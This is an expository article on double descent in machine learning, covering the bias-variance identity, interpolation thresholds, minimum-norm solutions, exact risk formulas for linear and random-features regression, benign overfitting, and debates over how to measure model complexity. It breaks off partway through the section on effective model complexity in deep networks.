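# Double descent: why test error can fall again after a model fits its training data exactly

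## Overfitting, the second descent and its early discoveries

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which, as a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. The textbook account of learning predicts the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named the pattern in 2019, although physicists and statisticians had observed the peak in simple models thirty years earlier.

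A learning procedure adjusts the p parameters of a model until its predictions match the labels of n training examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the object in it. Training error is the model's error on these examples, and test error is its error on new examples from the same source. Label noise means wrong or random labels in the training data, which experimenters often add on purpose. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any noise, so that training error is zero. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just do this. A model with more parameters than it needs to interpolate is overparameterised.

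*Deep Double Descent*, a blog post by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues on their own experiments, illustrates the usual worry about overfitting with noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. A straight line misses most of the points, while a cubic predicts well. As the polynomial's degree rises further, the fit bends towards the noise, and it predicts terribly at the degree where it first passes through every point.

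### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The standard analysis of overfitting starts from an identity for squared error. Let f(x) be the true value at input x, let the observed label be y = f(x) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and let h(x) be the prediction of a model fitted to a random training set. Averaged over training sets and noise,

E[(y − h(x))²] = (E[h(x)] − f(x))² + E[(h(x) − E[h(x)])²] + σ²

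The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the error of the average prediction over many possible training sets. The second is the variance, the scatter of predictions around that average. The third is noise that no model can remove. To derive the identity, one writes y − h(x) as the sum of the noise, the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and the gap between the average prediction and the actual prediction. Squaring and averaging this sum gives the three terms, because the cross terms average to zero.

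Textbooks also claim that bias falls and variance rises as a model gets larger. A larger model can come closer to f, but it also has more freedom to fit the chance features of one training set. The sum of bias and variance then follows a U-shaped curve, with the best model at the bottom. Neal's master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), traces the idea back at least to 1952 and credits a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat with bringing it to neural networks. The idea had real evidence behind it, since nearest-neighbour and kernel methods give clear U-shaped curves, and the variance in linear regression with fixed inputs grows in proportion to p.

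However, the identity itself does not imply a trade-off. As Neal stresses, it shows only that the terms add up, and it allows bias and variance to fall together. The result for linear regression also requires a matrix to be invertible, which it no longer is once p exceeds n. Even the 1992 experiments gave mixed evidence, since variance dipped in the networks with the most hidden units. Geman and his co-authors attributed this partly to convergence problems.

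### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks turned this gap in the argument into a practical puzzle. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still fitted all 50,000 training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. It reached this accuracy without regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting noise. Adding two common forms of regularisation, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy only to 89.05%.

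The random-label results suggest that training does not confine a large network to a small set of simple functions, because a small set could not match arbitrary labels. If training did confine the network this way, the classical theory would still apply. The results also make the usual guarantees on test error uninformative. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is how well the best function in a class matches random plus-or-minus labels on average. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks, and a bound on test error with a term that large is too loose to rule out any error rate.

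*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives a more general form of the difficulty. Suppose even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of cases because the labels are noisy. An interpolating model has zero training error and a test error of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q, however much data one collects. A theory that explains good prediction by showing the gap shrinks towards zero therefore cannot explain why such a model predicts well.

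### The curve from left to right

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proposed a single test error curve that includes both the U shape and the success of interpolating models. Its horizontal axis is the capacity of the model class, which they identify with the number of parameters.

At the far left, p is much smaller than n. The model is too simple, training and test error are close together, and extra parameters reduce both. After test error reaches the bottom of the U, it rises while training error keeps falling, as the textbooks predict. At the interpolation threshold, training error reaches zero and test error peaks. For a linear fit with one output, the threshold is at p = n, where there are as many equations as unknowns and, in general, exactly one solution. That solution must reproduce the noise as well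 as the signal, using features only weakly present in the data. In a test on handwritten digits, the model had no predictive ability at this point. To the right of the threshold, training error stays at zero and test error falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U.

For a classifier with K outputs, the threshold is near p = nK rather than p = n, because the model has to satisfy about nK equations. Belkin and colleagues therefore estimate that a network may need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes. Many networks trained on ImageNet at the time were smaller than that and belonged on the classical side of the curve.

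### Smoother functions in larger classes

Every model to the right of the threshold has the same training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data in this region, and the model's predictions depend on which one the training procedure selects. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Suppose one training example requires a₁ = 2. The only solution has length 2. Adding an identical second feature changes the requirement to a₁ + a₂ = 2. The vector (2, 0) still meets it, but the minimum-norm solution is now (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41.

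In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the interpolating solution with the smallest norm without an explicit constraint. It changes the coefficients only along the feature vectors of the training examples, and the smallest-norm solution is the only interpolating solution that can be built from those vectors.

Belkin and colleagues argue that functions with smaller norms tend to be smoother, and that a larger class contains smoother functions that still pass through every point. Their one-dimensional example fits 10 data points with a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training is a linear fit of the second layer. Each feature is a function that is zero on one side of a randomly placed kink and a sloped straight line on the other. Fitting the points exactly means solving 10 equations with one unknown per feature. Models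 with 40 and 4,000 features are therefore both past the threshold, and both fit all the points. The coefficient norm, scaled by the square root of the number of features, is about 695 for the smaller model and about 159 for the larger, whose curve also looks smoother.

Extra features can always shorten the raw coefficient vector without changing the function. If the same function is spread evenly over N features, each coefficient shrinks like 1/N and the vector's length shrinks like 1/√N. Multiplying the length by √N cancels this effect, so the drop from 695 to 159 reflects a different function. As the number of features grows without limit, the fits approach the smallest-norm interpolating function in an infinite class. On this account, the norm should peak at the threshold and then decline, as it did in the digit experiment.

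It is less clear how far this explains good prediction. Belkin and colleagues proved that the largest error of an interpolating function is at most the sum of its norm and the true function's norm, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as n grows. The bound is therefore tightest for the interpolating function with the smallest norm. But the theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true function lies in the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the wider habit of describing a small norm as simplicity. Classical theorems connect good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas the new explanations rely on a property of one chosen function. Calling that property simplicity, they argue, hides a substantive assumption about the problem.

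The polynomial example partly supports them. At degree 1,000, gradient descent finds a curve that passes through all the noisy points and still follows the cubic closely. A reader of the blog post pointed out that this depends on how the polynomials used as features are scaled, because the original scaling favours low degrees. When every polynomial was rescaled to the same size, a fit of very high degree overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the test at degree 10,000 and got a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes, still much better than the fit at degree 20. The second descent therefore still occurred after rescaling, but the quality of the final model depended on how "small" was defined.

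### Peaks before 2019

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had published the 2019 paper, disputed that paper's suggestion that the pattern may have been historically overlooked. In 1989 Vallet and two co-authors had trained linear classifiers on artificial data with the minimum-norm solution and found double descent, though they plotted error against the number of examples (n) rather than the number of parameters (p). This difference matters little because the behavior depends on the ratio n/p, which can cross 1 when either quantity changes. In 1990 the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result, showing that for certain very large models the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio moves away from 1. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*,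 also find the essential structure of double descent in the early physics of the perceptron, the simplest neural network.

In pattern recognition the effect became known as peaking. Robert Duin showed it on real data in 2000, this time with the number of features on the horizontal axis, and his curves look much like those of 2019. Loog, Viering and Mey, in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019), thought Duin was probably the first to demonstrate such behaviour experimentally, but the later letter credits Vallet. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin had already found that adding purely random features could improve a classifier at n = p. The features carried no information, but they moved the model off the peak. "Peaking" also refers to a rise in error as features accumulate, which is related to the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of data to become sparser as the number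 of dimensions grows. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns against confusing the two uses.

The older work did not find a peak for every model. Duin's experiments showed none for the linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest margin between two classes, and Opper's calculations showed none for a closely related perceptron. Whether a peak appears when n equals p therefore also depends on the rule for choosing a solution. Loog and colleagues accept that the 2019 findings go significantly further than this literature, since they include two-layer networks and random forests, which average many decision trees.

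### Fitting as a jamming problem

Shortly before double descent had a name, a group of physicists found the same peak through the study of grains and packed particles. As more particles are added to a box, they reach a density at which they no longer fit without pressing on one another, and together they become a rigid solid. Physicists call this the jamming transition. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) matched it term by term to the training of a network. The positions of the particles correspond to the parameters, the energy of overlapping particles to the training loss, the density to n/p, and separating two particles to fitting one example.

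Each example is thus a constraint that the network must give the right answer by a fixed margin. With few parameters, training leaves some constraints unmet and the loss stays above zero. The interpolation threshold is the smallest number of parameters, p, at which training can meet all the constraints.

The analogy also gives an upper limit on the threshold. For training to get stuck at a positive loss, the unmet constraints must block every direction in which the loss would otherwise curve downwards. The number of such directions grows in proportion to p, while at most n constraints can be unmet, so once p exceeds some multiple of n there are too few constraints to stop training from reaching zero loss. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) puts the limit at about 4n parameters for networks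 built from the kinked units described above. The argument is not a full proof, because it relies on properties of the loss that the researchers measured in their own networks. In experiments, the threshold rose in proportion to n for random data. It was much lower and rose more slowly for handwritten digits, so it depends on the structure of the data as well as the number of examples.

Counting constraints explains when a network can fit its data, but not why test error should be highest at that point. Spigler and colleagues measured test error and found a sharp cusp at the transition, as Advani and Saxe had in 2017 in a smaller network. The group later linked the cusp to a blow-up in the norm of the network's output function, an explanation close to Belkin's. The perceptron also has a cusp, but it differs from these networks in that its test error eventually increases with size.

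### Why the curve was easy to miss

Although the peak was known in two fields, most machine learning researchers still expected a U-shaped curve. Belkin and colleagues offered several reasons. Seeing the whole curve requires a family of models that can grow without limit, and classical statistics mostly studied linear models with a small, fixed set of features. Statisticians who did use richer families almost always added smoothing or regularisation, which can prevent interpolation and flatten the peak. Random features models could have revealed the peak, but they were originally designed to save computation, which they do only when there are far fewer features than examples.

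With neural networks, the obstacles were more practical. Small networks are sensitive to their random starting weights, and the resulting scatter can hide the curve. The peak is also narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few sizes may miss it and conclude that bigger is better. Practitioners also usually stop training when error on held-out data stops improving. When Spigler and colleagues plotted each network's lowest test error during training instead of its final test error, the peak disappeared.

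## What exactly solvable models prove

Early stopping removed the peak in test error in Spigler and colleagues' networks. Linear regression can show why, because its test error has an exact formula when the features are random and the numbers of training examples and features are both large.

### Why noise is magnified at p = n

Let each row of a matrix X hold the features of one training example. The labels are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the p true coefficients and ε is label noise with variance σ². The singular value decomposition splits X into matched pairs of directions: a unit vector vᵢ in the space of coefficients, a unit vector uᵢ in the space of labels, and a singular value sᵢ that measures how much the training inputs vary along vᵢ. The minimum-norm solution is the sum, over the nonzero singular values, of

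(uᵢ · y / sᵢ) vᵢ

Substituting Xβ + ε for y shows that noise adds an error of uᵢ · ε / sᵢ along each direction, with a mean square of σ²/sᵢ². This error is therefore largest, on average, along the directions in which the inputs vary least.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, used random matrix theory to find how small the singular values become. They scaled the inputs so that each example has an average squared length of 1. As n and p grow together, the smallest nonzero value of s² approaches (√(n/p) − 1)². With twice as many examples as parameters, this is about 0.17, so the direction with the smallest nonzero singular value multiplies the noise variance by about 6. With half as many examples as parameters, it is about 0.09, and the multiplier is about 12. At n = p the limit is zero, so the multiplier grows without bound. Beyond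 this threshold, p − n directions have a singular value of zero. Gradient descent never moves along them, so they pick up no noise, and the nonzero singular values move away from zero again.

Advani and Saxe also followed the error through training. Suppose the weights start at zero, and let w² be the average squared size of a true coefficient. After training for time t, a direction with λ = s² contributes

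w² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

The first term is signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise it has already fitted. While λt is small, the second term is only about σ²λt². The factor 1/λ appears in full only after a time of order 1/λ, which is very long for the weakest directions. Stopping early therefore lets the model learn the strong directions before it fits much noise in the weak ones. In an example with five times as much signal as noise, the best stopping time gave an error within 3% of that from the optimal ridge penalty, which no method can beat under the Gaussian assumptions used. Early stopping falls slightly short because each direction has its own best stopping time. It also needs small initial weights, because training leaves the weights in some directions at their starting values.

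### The limiting risk, with numbers

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution, which is its expected test error minus the unavoidable σ². Their simplest case has independent features with mean zero and variance one. Let g = p/n and let r² be the squared length of β. As n and p grow with g fixed, the excess risk approaches

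σ² g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) when g > 1

Below the threshold, the whole risk is variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formula gives:

| g = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

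A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 5, so every fit between about g = 0.83 and g = 1.25 is worse than no fit. The second descent reaches its lowest risk, 3.47, near g = 1.8, but every model with g below about 0.78 has a lower risk than that. Double descent occurs in this model, but the best fit is underparameterised.

The bias rises with p because the minimum-norm solution is built only from the n training inputs, which capture a share n/p of the true coefficient vector. The formula for the norm also qualifies Belkin and colleagues' account of the second descent, because the norm keeps falling after the risk has started to rise again, as the shrinkage removes signal along with noise. The solution's expected squared norm falls from about 14.5 at g = 1.1 to 0.61 at g = 10, whereas the true vector's is 5.

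### When the larger model wins

The calculation above assumes the model always contains every relevant feature, so enlarging it adds no information. In practice, a small model usually leaves out part of the signal. Hastie and colleagues represent this misspecification by letting the observed features carry a fraction κ of the signal. The missing part, r²(1 − κ), adds directly to the risk and also acts as extra label noise. Adding features can then reduce both bias and variance.

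In one of their examples, the missing fraction shrinks as (1 + g)^(−1.5). With σ² = 1 and r² = 5 as before, the best model below the threshold has a risk of about 4.9, and a model with g = 3.5 reaches about 4.3. The second descent now gets to a modestly lower risk than the first, but the risk climbs back towards 5 for very large g.

The gain is larger when many features measure the same few hidden quantities. Hastie and colleagues analysed a model in which a few latent variables determine the label, and each observed feature is a noisy mixture of them. Each new feature helps average out the measurement noise. For natural settings, the risk keeps falling as g increases beyond the threshold, and it reaches its lowest value as g goes to infinity.

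The amount of label noise also affects whether the largest model beats predicting zero. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) derives the exact limiting risk for a target made of D Fourier coefficients, extending an earlier noise-free formula to noisy data and to both sides of the threshold. The paper scales the target so that its total squared size is 1, so predicting zero has a risk of 1. Suppose the learner sees 40% of the D measurements. If the total noise is 0.5, fitting all D coefficients gives a risk of 0.8, while no model below the threshold has a risk under 1. If the total noise is 2, fitting all D coefficients gives a risk of 1.4, which is worse than predicting zero.

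### Ridge penalties remove the peak

A ridge penalty adds λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the training objective. This replaces the factor 1/s in each direction with s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small s is. In the worked example, Hastie and colleagues' formula for the best penalty gives risks of about 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 at g = 0.9, 1 and 1.1, compared with 9, infinity and 10.45 without a penalty. At g = 10, the penalty only lowers the risk from 4.61 to 4.59. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same limiting risk in this setting and doesn't require knowing the signal or noise level.

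Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a stronger statement for uncorrelated Gaussian features. With the best penalty, an extra training example never raises the expected risk, for any finite n and p and any true coefficients. Their proof writes the excess risk as the expected value of a sum over all p directions of

σ²/(sᵢ² + pσ²/r²)

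Another training example adds a row to X, which cannot lower any singular value, so no term in the sum can rise. A similar result has been proved for model size. When the model sees a random d-dimensional projection of a larger input and uses the best penalty, increasing d never raises the test error.

These guarantees depend on the data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two features, only one of which is active in any example. The first is active in 98% of examples, always with the label 1. The second is active in the rest, with a label of +20 or −20 at random. The expected error of tuned ridge regression rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two, because a single penalty has to suit both a noiseless feature and a very noisy one. They conjectured that more data never increases this error for correlated Gaussian features with uniform noise. They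 also found that tuning weight decay, the usual ridge penalty for networks, made the test error of five-layer image networks fall almost steadily with size, although the best setting varied between sizes.

### Random features and peaks without label noise

Linear regression ties the number of parameters to the dimension of the input. A random features model separates the two, which makes it a closer match for a network that grows wider on a fixed task. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found its exact limiting test error under these conditions:

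- The inputs and the first-layer weights are uniformly random on a sphere in d dimensions.
- The number of features N, the number of examples n and the dimension d all grow in fixed proportion.
- The target is a linear function, possibly with a random nonlinear part added.
- The second layer is a ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty, which then shrinks towards zero.

The error peaks at N = n. For a fixed penalty, the lowest error repeatedly appeared when N was far larger than n. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, the best penalty is zero, so the model with the lowest error is extremely overparameterised and interpolates the training data. Unlike Hastie and colleagues' misspecified model, this model needs no hand-picked rule for how quickly the missing signal disappears.

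The peak at N = n persists even when the labels contain no noise. The misspecified linear model suggests why. When σ² = 0, the missing signal r²(1 − κ) still acts as noise and is still multiplied by 1/(g − 1). Mei and Montanari attribute the noise-free peak to bias, but they average over label noise only, so their bias includes scatter from the random choice of inputs and features. Some of that scatter would count as variance if they also averaged over training sets.

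The theorem applies when n goes to infinity first and the penalty then goes to zero. Mei and Montanari conjectured, but did not prove, that reversing the order gives the same answer.

### When fitting noise is harmless

None of this yet explains how a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found when the minimum-norm solution does so. Their answer depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the feature covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions. They define two effective ranks for the directions after the k-th:

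rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both quantities equal the number of those directions. They are smaller when the variances are uneven. Let m be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²(m/n + n/Rₘ)

to the risk. The first term is the usual cost of estimating m strong directions. The second is the cost of storing the remaining noise in the weak directions, which is low when there are far more of them than examples. A separate condition protects the signal: r₀ must be small compared with n.

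Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then m = 10 and Rₘ = 100,000, so the noise adds about 0.02σ² to the test error, up to constants. Since r₀ is only 20, the signal is also fairly well preserved. Independent features with equal variance can never meet both conditions, because r₀ and R₀ both equal p, which would have to be much smaller than n to preserve the signal and much larger than n to absorb the noise.

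The weak directions work like a hidden ridge penalty. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, made this exact to leading order. They showed that the minimum-norm solution is distributed like a ridge estimate in a simpler problem, with a higher noise level and a penalty τ that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)

In the example above, τ is about 0.01, which preserves 99% of the signal in each strong direction and 1% in each weak one. For uncorrelated features with variance one, τ = g − 1. The hidden penalty is therefore zero at the interpolation threshold and grows with the size of the model, which explains both the peak and the second descent. Earlier work inferred such a penalty from formulas for the risk, whereas Han and Xu's result covers the distribution of the solution.

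Harmless interpolation requires a fairly special set of eigenvalues. Bartlett and colleagues considered eigenvalues that stay fixed as n grows and decline like k^(−α) with a logarithmic correction. They showed that α must be exactly 1 and that the correction must be strong enough to keep the sum of the eigenvalues finite. Harmless interpolation is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions grows faster than n and every direction contains a little independent noise.

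Mallinar and colleagues, in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), classified the remaining cases by what happens to the test error as the amount of data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it settles at a finite level above that value, and catastrophic if it diverges. Their approximation for kernel regression gives tempered overfitting, with a limiting test error of ασ², when the eigenvalues decline like k^(−α) with α above 1. Eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of k lead to catastrophic overfitting. A model in the tempered class can interpolate noisy data and still predict usefully, even if it isn't close to optimal.

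A simulation suggests that weak directions may absorb even gross errors. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, added large outliers to the training data and tested on clean data. With enough features, the minimum-norm solution predicted better than several methods designed to resist outliers. Part of this advantage may come from shrinkage, because a model that predicts nearly zero can beat one that outliers have badly distorted. Werner's basic set-up has 50 training examples and up to 3,000 features, and with 3,000 uncorrelated features the fit retains only about 1/60 of the signal.

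### More than one peak

If the features fall into groups with very different variances, each group can produce its own peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues used 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and placed most of the signal in the low-variance group. As the number of examples rose, the test error of the unpenalised fit peaked near n = 15, where there were just enough examples to fit the high-variance features, and again at n = 30. A tuned ridge penalty removed both peaks.

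D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020), found two peaks in test error with different causes in random features models and neural networks. One occurs when the number of training examples equals the input dimension, and the other when it equals the number of parameters. The first peak comes only from label noise. A ridge penalty has little effect on it because the nonlinear part of the features already acts as a penalty. The second peak also comes from the random choice of features, so it appears even without noise, and a ridge penalty suppresses it.

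Test error can fall more than twice. Chen, Min, Belkin and Karbasi, in *Multiple Descent: Design Your Own Generalization Curve* (2020), proved that one can choose the features of a linear regression so that its error curve has any number of peaks, at chosen positions. The number of descents therefore depends on both the data and the fitting procedure.

### What survives of the trade-off

The bias-variance identity still holds for all these curves. The theorems refute only the assumption that variance always grows with the number of parameters. In the worked example, variance rises to infinity at the threshold and then falls to 0.11 at g = 10.

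This conclusion also holds if we average over whole training sets, rather than holding the inputs fixed and averaging over noise alone, as Hastie and colleagues do. For g above 1, this moves r²(1/g)(1 − 1/g) from squared bias to variance, making the variance about 10.4 at g = 1.1, 2.5 at 1.8 and 0.6 at 10. There is still a trade-off beyond the threshold in this model, but it is reversed, with larger models having more bias and less variance. When extra features capture signal that smaller models miss, bias and variance can both fall for a while.

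These proofs apply to neural networks in a more limited way. In lazy training, a network's weights barely change, so its output is almost a linear function of those changes. Its features are its gradients at the starting weights. The regression theorems then apply if these features can be replaced by Gaussian ones with the same covariance. Hastie and colleagues proved that this replacement is valid for one simple nonlinear model, but warned that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise cautions that theorems about lazy training may not explain feature learning.

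In every model above, the covariance of the features is fixed before training, and its eigenvalues determine where the peaks lie and how much noise the weak directions can absorb. A network that learns its features changes that covariance as it trains, partly in response to the noisy labels. The proofs therefore cannot establish where such a network's peak will be or whether it will have a second descent.

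## Experiments on model size and data, and the dispute over measuring complexity

The proofs do not cover networks that learn their own features, so the evidence for double descent in those networks comes from experiments. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues traced the full error curve for several kinds of model, and Nakkiran and colleagues then did the same for much larger networks. Critics accept most of these curves but dispute what the horizontal axes measure.

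### The 2019 experiments

Belkin and colleagues trained random features models on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features and then fell below its lowest point before the peak. A kernel machine, the limit of these models with infinitely many features, predicted better than every finite model. Experiments on photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts gave similar curves.

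The neural networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 4,000 digits. With ten classes, the expected threshold is 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and test error peaked near there. To reduce the variation caused by random starting weights, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. They used random weights for networks above the threshold.

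For decision trees, the experimenters had to combine two measures of model size on one axis. A tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. It cannot have more leaves than training examples, so a single tree cannot grow far beyond interpolation. The experimenters first increased the maximum number of leaves in one tree to 2,000, then kept that limit and averaged up to 20 trees. Test error peaked around the point where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. For boosting, which fits small trees one after another to the errors that remain, they added trees until the model interpolated and then averaged several such models.

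### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that each of the non-neural curves joins two different ways of adding parameters. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, test error followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, it only fell. They could move or remove the peak by changing the point at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Boosting behaved the same way.

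Other experiments support the view that double descent in trees depends on how complexity is measured. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, had already objected to measuring a forest's complexity by its total size, because a bound from learning theory depends on the average complexity of its trees. When they fixed the number of trees at 256 and let each tree grow, test error had a single descent on four of five datasets and rose slightly at the end on the fifth. Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, predicted drug resistance from 500 tuberculosis genomes and found double descent only when he combined leaves per tree and number of trees on one axis. With 100 leaves per tree, squared error fell from 0.136 for one tree to 0.097 for 50 trees.

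In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the experimenter only ever adds features. Curth and colleagues located it in the minimum-norm solution. They proved that, when p exceeds n, this solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure:

1. Ignore the labels and find the n directions in feature space along which the training inputs vary.
2. Fit an ordinary regression with one coefficient for each of these n directions.

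Features beyond p = n add no fitted dimensions. They only improve the set of directions, which tends to capture more of the variation in the inputs.

Curth and colleagues then varied the two steps separately. Fitting more directions produced a U-shaped error curve, while adding features with the number of directions fixed only lowered the error. By choosing when to switch from one step to the other, they could create several peaks, or a second descent in models that never interpolate. So in these models the second descent comes from the change in how parameters are added, and the interpolation threshold matters only because the change happens there under the minimum-norm rule.

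None of this contradicts the theorems about linear regression. With the minimum-norm solution, test error still peaks at p = n as features are added, but Curth and colleagues deny that p measures complexity on both sides of that peak.

### The effective number of parameters

Their alternative measure uses the fact that all these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

h(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

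The weights describe how strongly the prediction at x depends on each label. For m test inputs, the effective number of parameters is

p_eff = (n/m) Σⱼ [s₁(xⱼ)² + … + sₙ(xⱼ)²]

where the outer sum runs over the test inputs. A method that averages the k nearest labels gives each of them a weight of 1/k. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so p_eff = n/k.

The value of p_eff depends on whether it is computed on training or test inputs. On the training inputs, it equals p for ordinary regression with p below n. Once a regression interpolates, it predicts each training label from that label alone, so p_eff stays at n no matter how many features are added. On test inputs, p_eff can still change, and in all three experiments it fell as the models grew past the switch. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p_eff, the points from the second descent folded back to the left and formed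 ordinary U-shaped curves. They deliberately left deep networks out of the study.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reply that this measure is implicitly defined through test error, so it rules out double descent by construction. Their proof supposes that the labels are pure noise with variance σ². The expected squared error on a new example is then the variance of its own label plus the variance of the weighted sum of training labels, which together come to

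σ²(1 + p_eff/n)

Plotted against p_eff, this is a straight line, which cannot have a peak.

Real labels also contain signal, so the reply is too strong as stated. In the worked regression example with σ² = 1 and r² = 5, a model with p = n/10 and one with p = 10n both have p_eff = n/9, but their excess risks are 0.11 and 4.61. The measure does not determine test error. It is a rescaling of the variance from label noise. Where that variance causes the peak, plotting test error against the measure must remove the peak, so the recovered U is weak evidence that the classical theory was right. The measure may still be useful in practice because it requires no test labels. Curth and colleagues used it to choose among boosted models that all had zero training error.

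### A measure based on features

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that depends on how a model represents its inputs. Let φ(x) be the feature vector for input x. Their feature-similarity complexity is

1 − average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′))

over pairs of inputs. If every input has the same feature vector, the complexity is 0 and the model can only predict a constant. If the vectors are all perpendicular, it is 1, and the prediction at one input places no restriction on the prediction at another. For networks and boosting, the features are the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters. These change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over the training steps and give more weight to steps that reduce the loss more.

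The two measures lead to different verdicts on whether a second descent remains:

| Model | Against effective parameters | Against feature similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | No | Yes |
| Forests | No | Yes |
| Boosting | No | No |
| Neural networks | Not tested | No |

Forests show most clearly why the two measures disagree. Averaging more trees cancels noise in the predictions, which lowers the effective number of parameters. It also lets the forest draw finer distinctions between inputs, which raises feature-similarity complexity. The disagreement is thus partly about whether "complexity" should mean how sensitive the fitted predictor is to its labels or how flexible the model that produced it is. For networks, feature-similarity complexity does not cleanly separate the two, because its average depends on the course of training.

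Allerbo and Schön also question the change of starting weights in the 2019 networks. When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 digits, the second descent began exactly where training switched from inherited weights to random ones. The larger, randomly started networks were also less complex by Allerbo and Schön's measure. They conclude that double descent in this case may well be an artefact of the switch.

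The switch cannot explain every such curve, though. Belkin and colleagues also trained networks of every size to recognize digits, starting from random weights. The results were more scattered, but double descent was still clear. Allerbo and Schön used the same random starting scheme for all their networks for telling cats from dogs, and test error still showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew. The double descent disappeared only when they plotted error against feature-similarity complexity, which eventually fell as the networks became larger.

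### Effective model complexity in deep networks

Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples n for which its training error, averaged over random training sets of that size, is at most a small number ε. The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training. Longer training therefore raises the measure, and labels that are harder to fit lower it.

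Their hypothesis has three parts:

- When effective model complexity is sufficiently below n, any change that raises it lowers test error.
- When it is sufficiently above n, any change that raises it also lowers test error.
- When it is close to n, a change that raises it may raise or lower test error.

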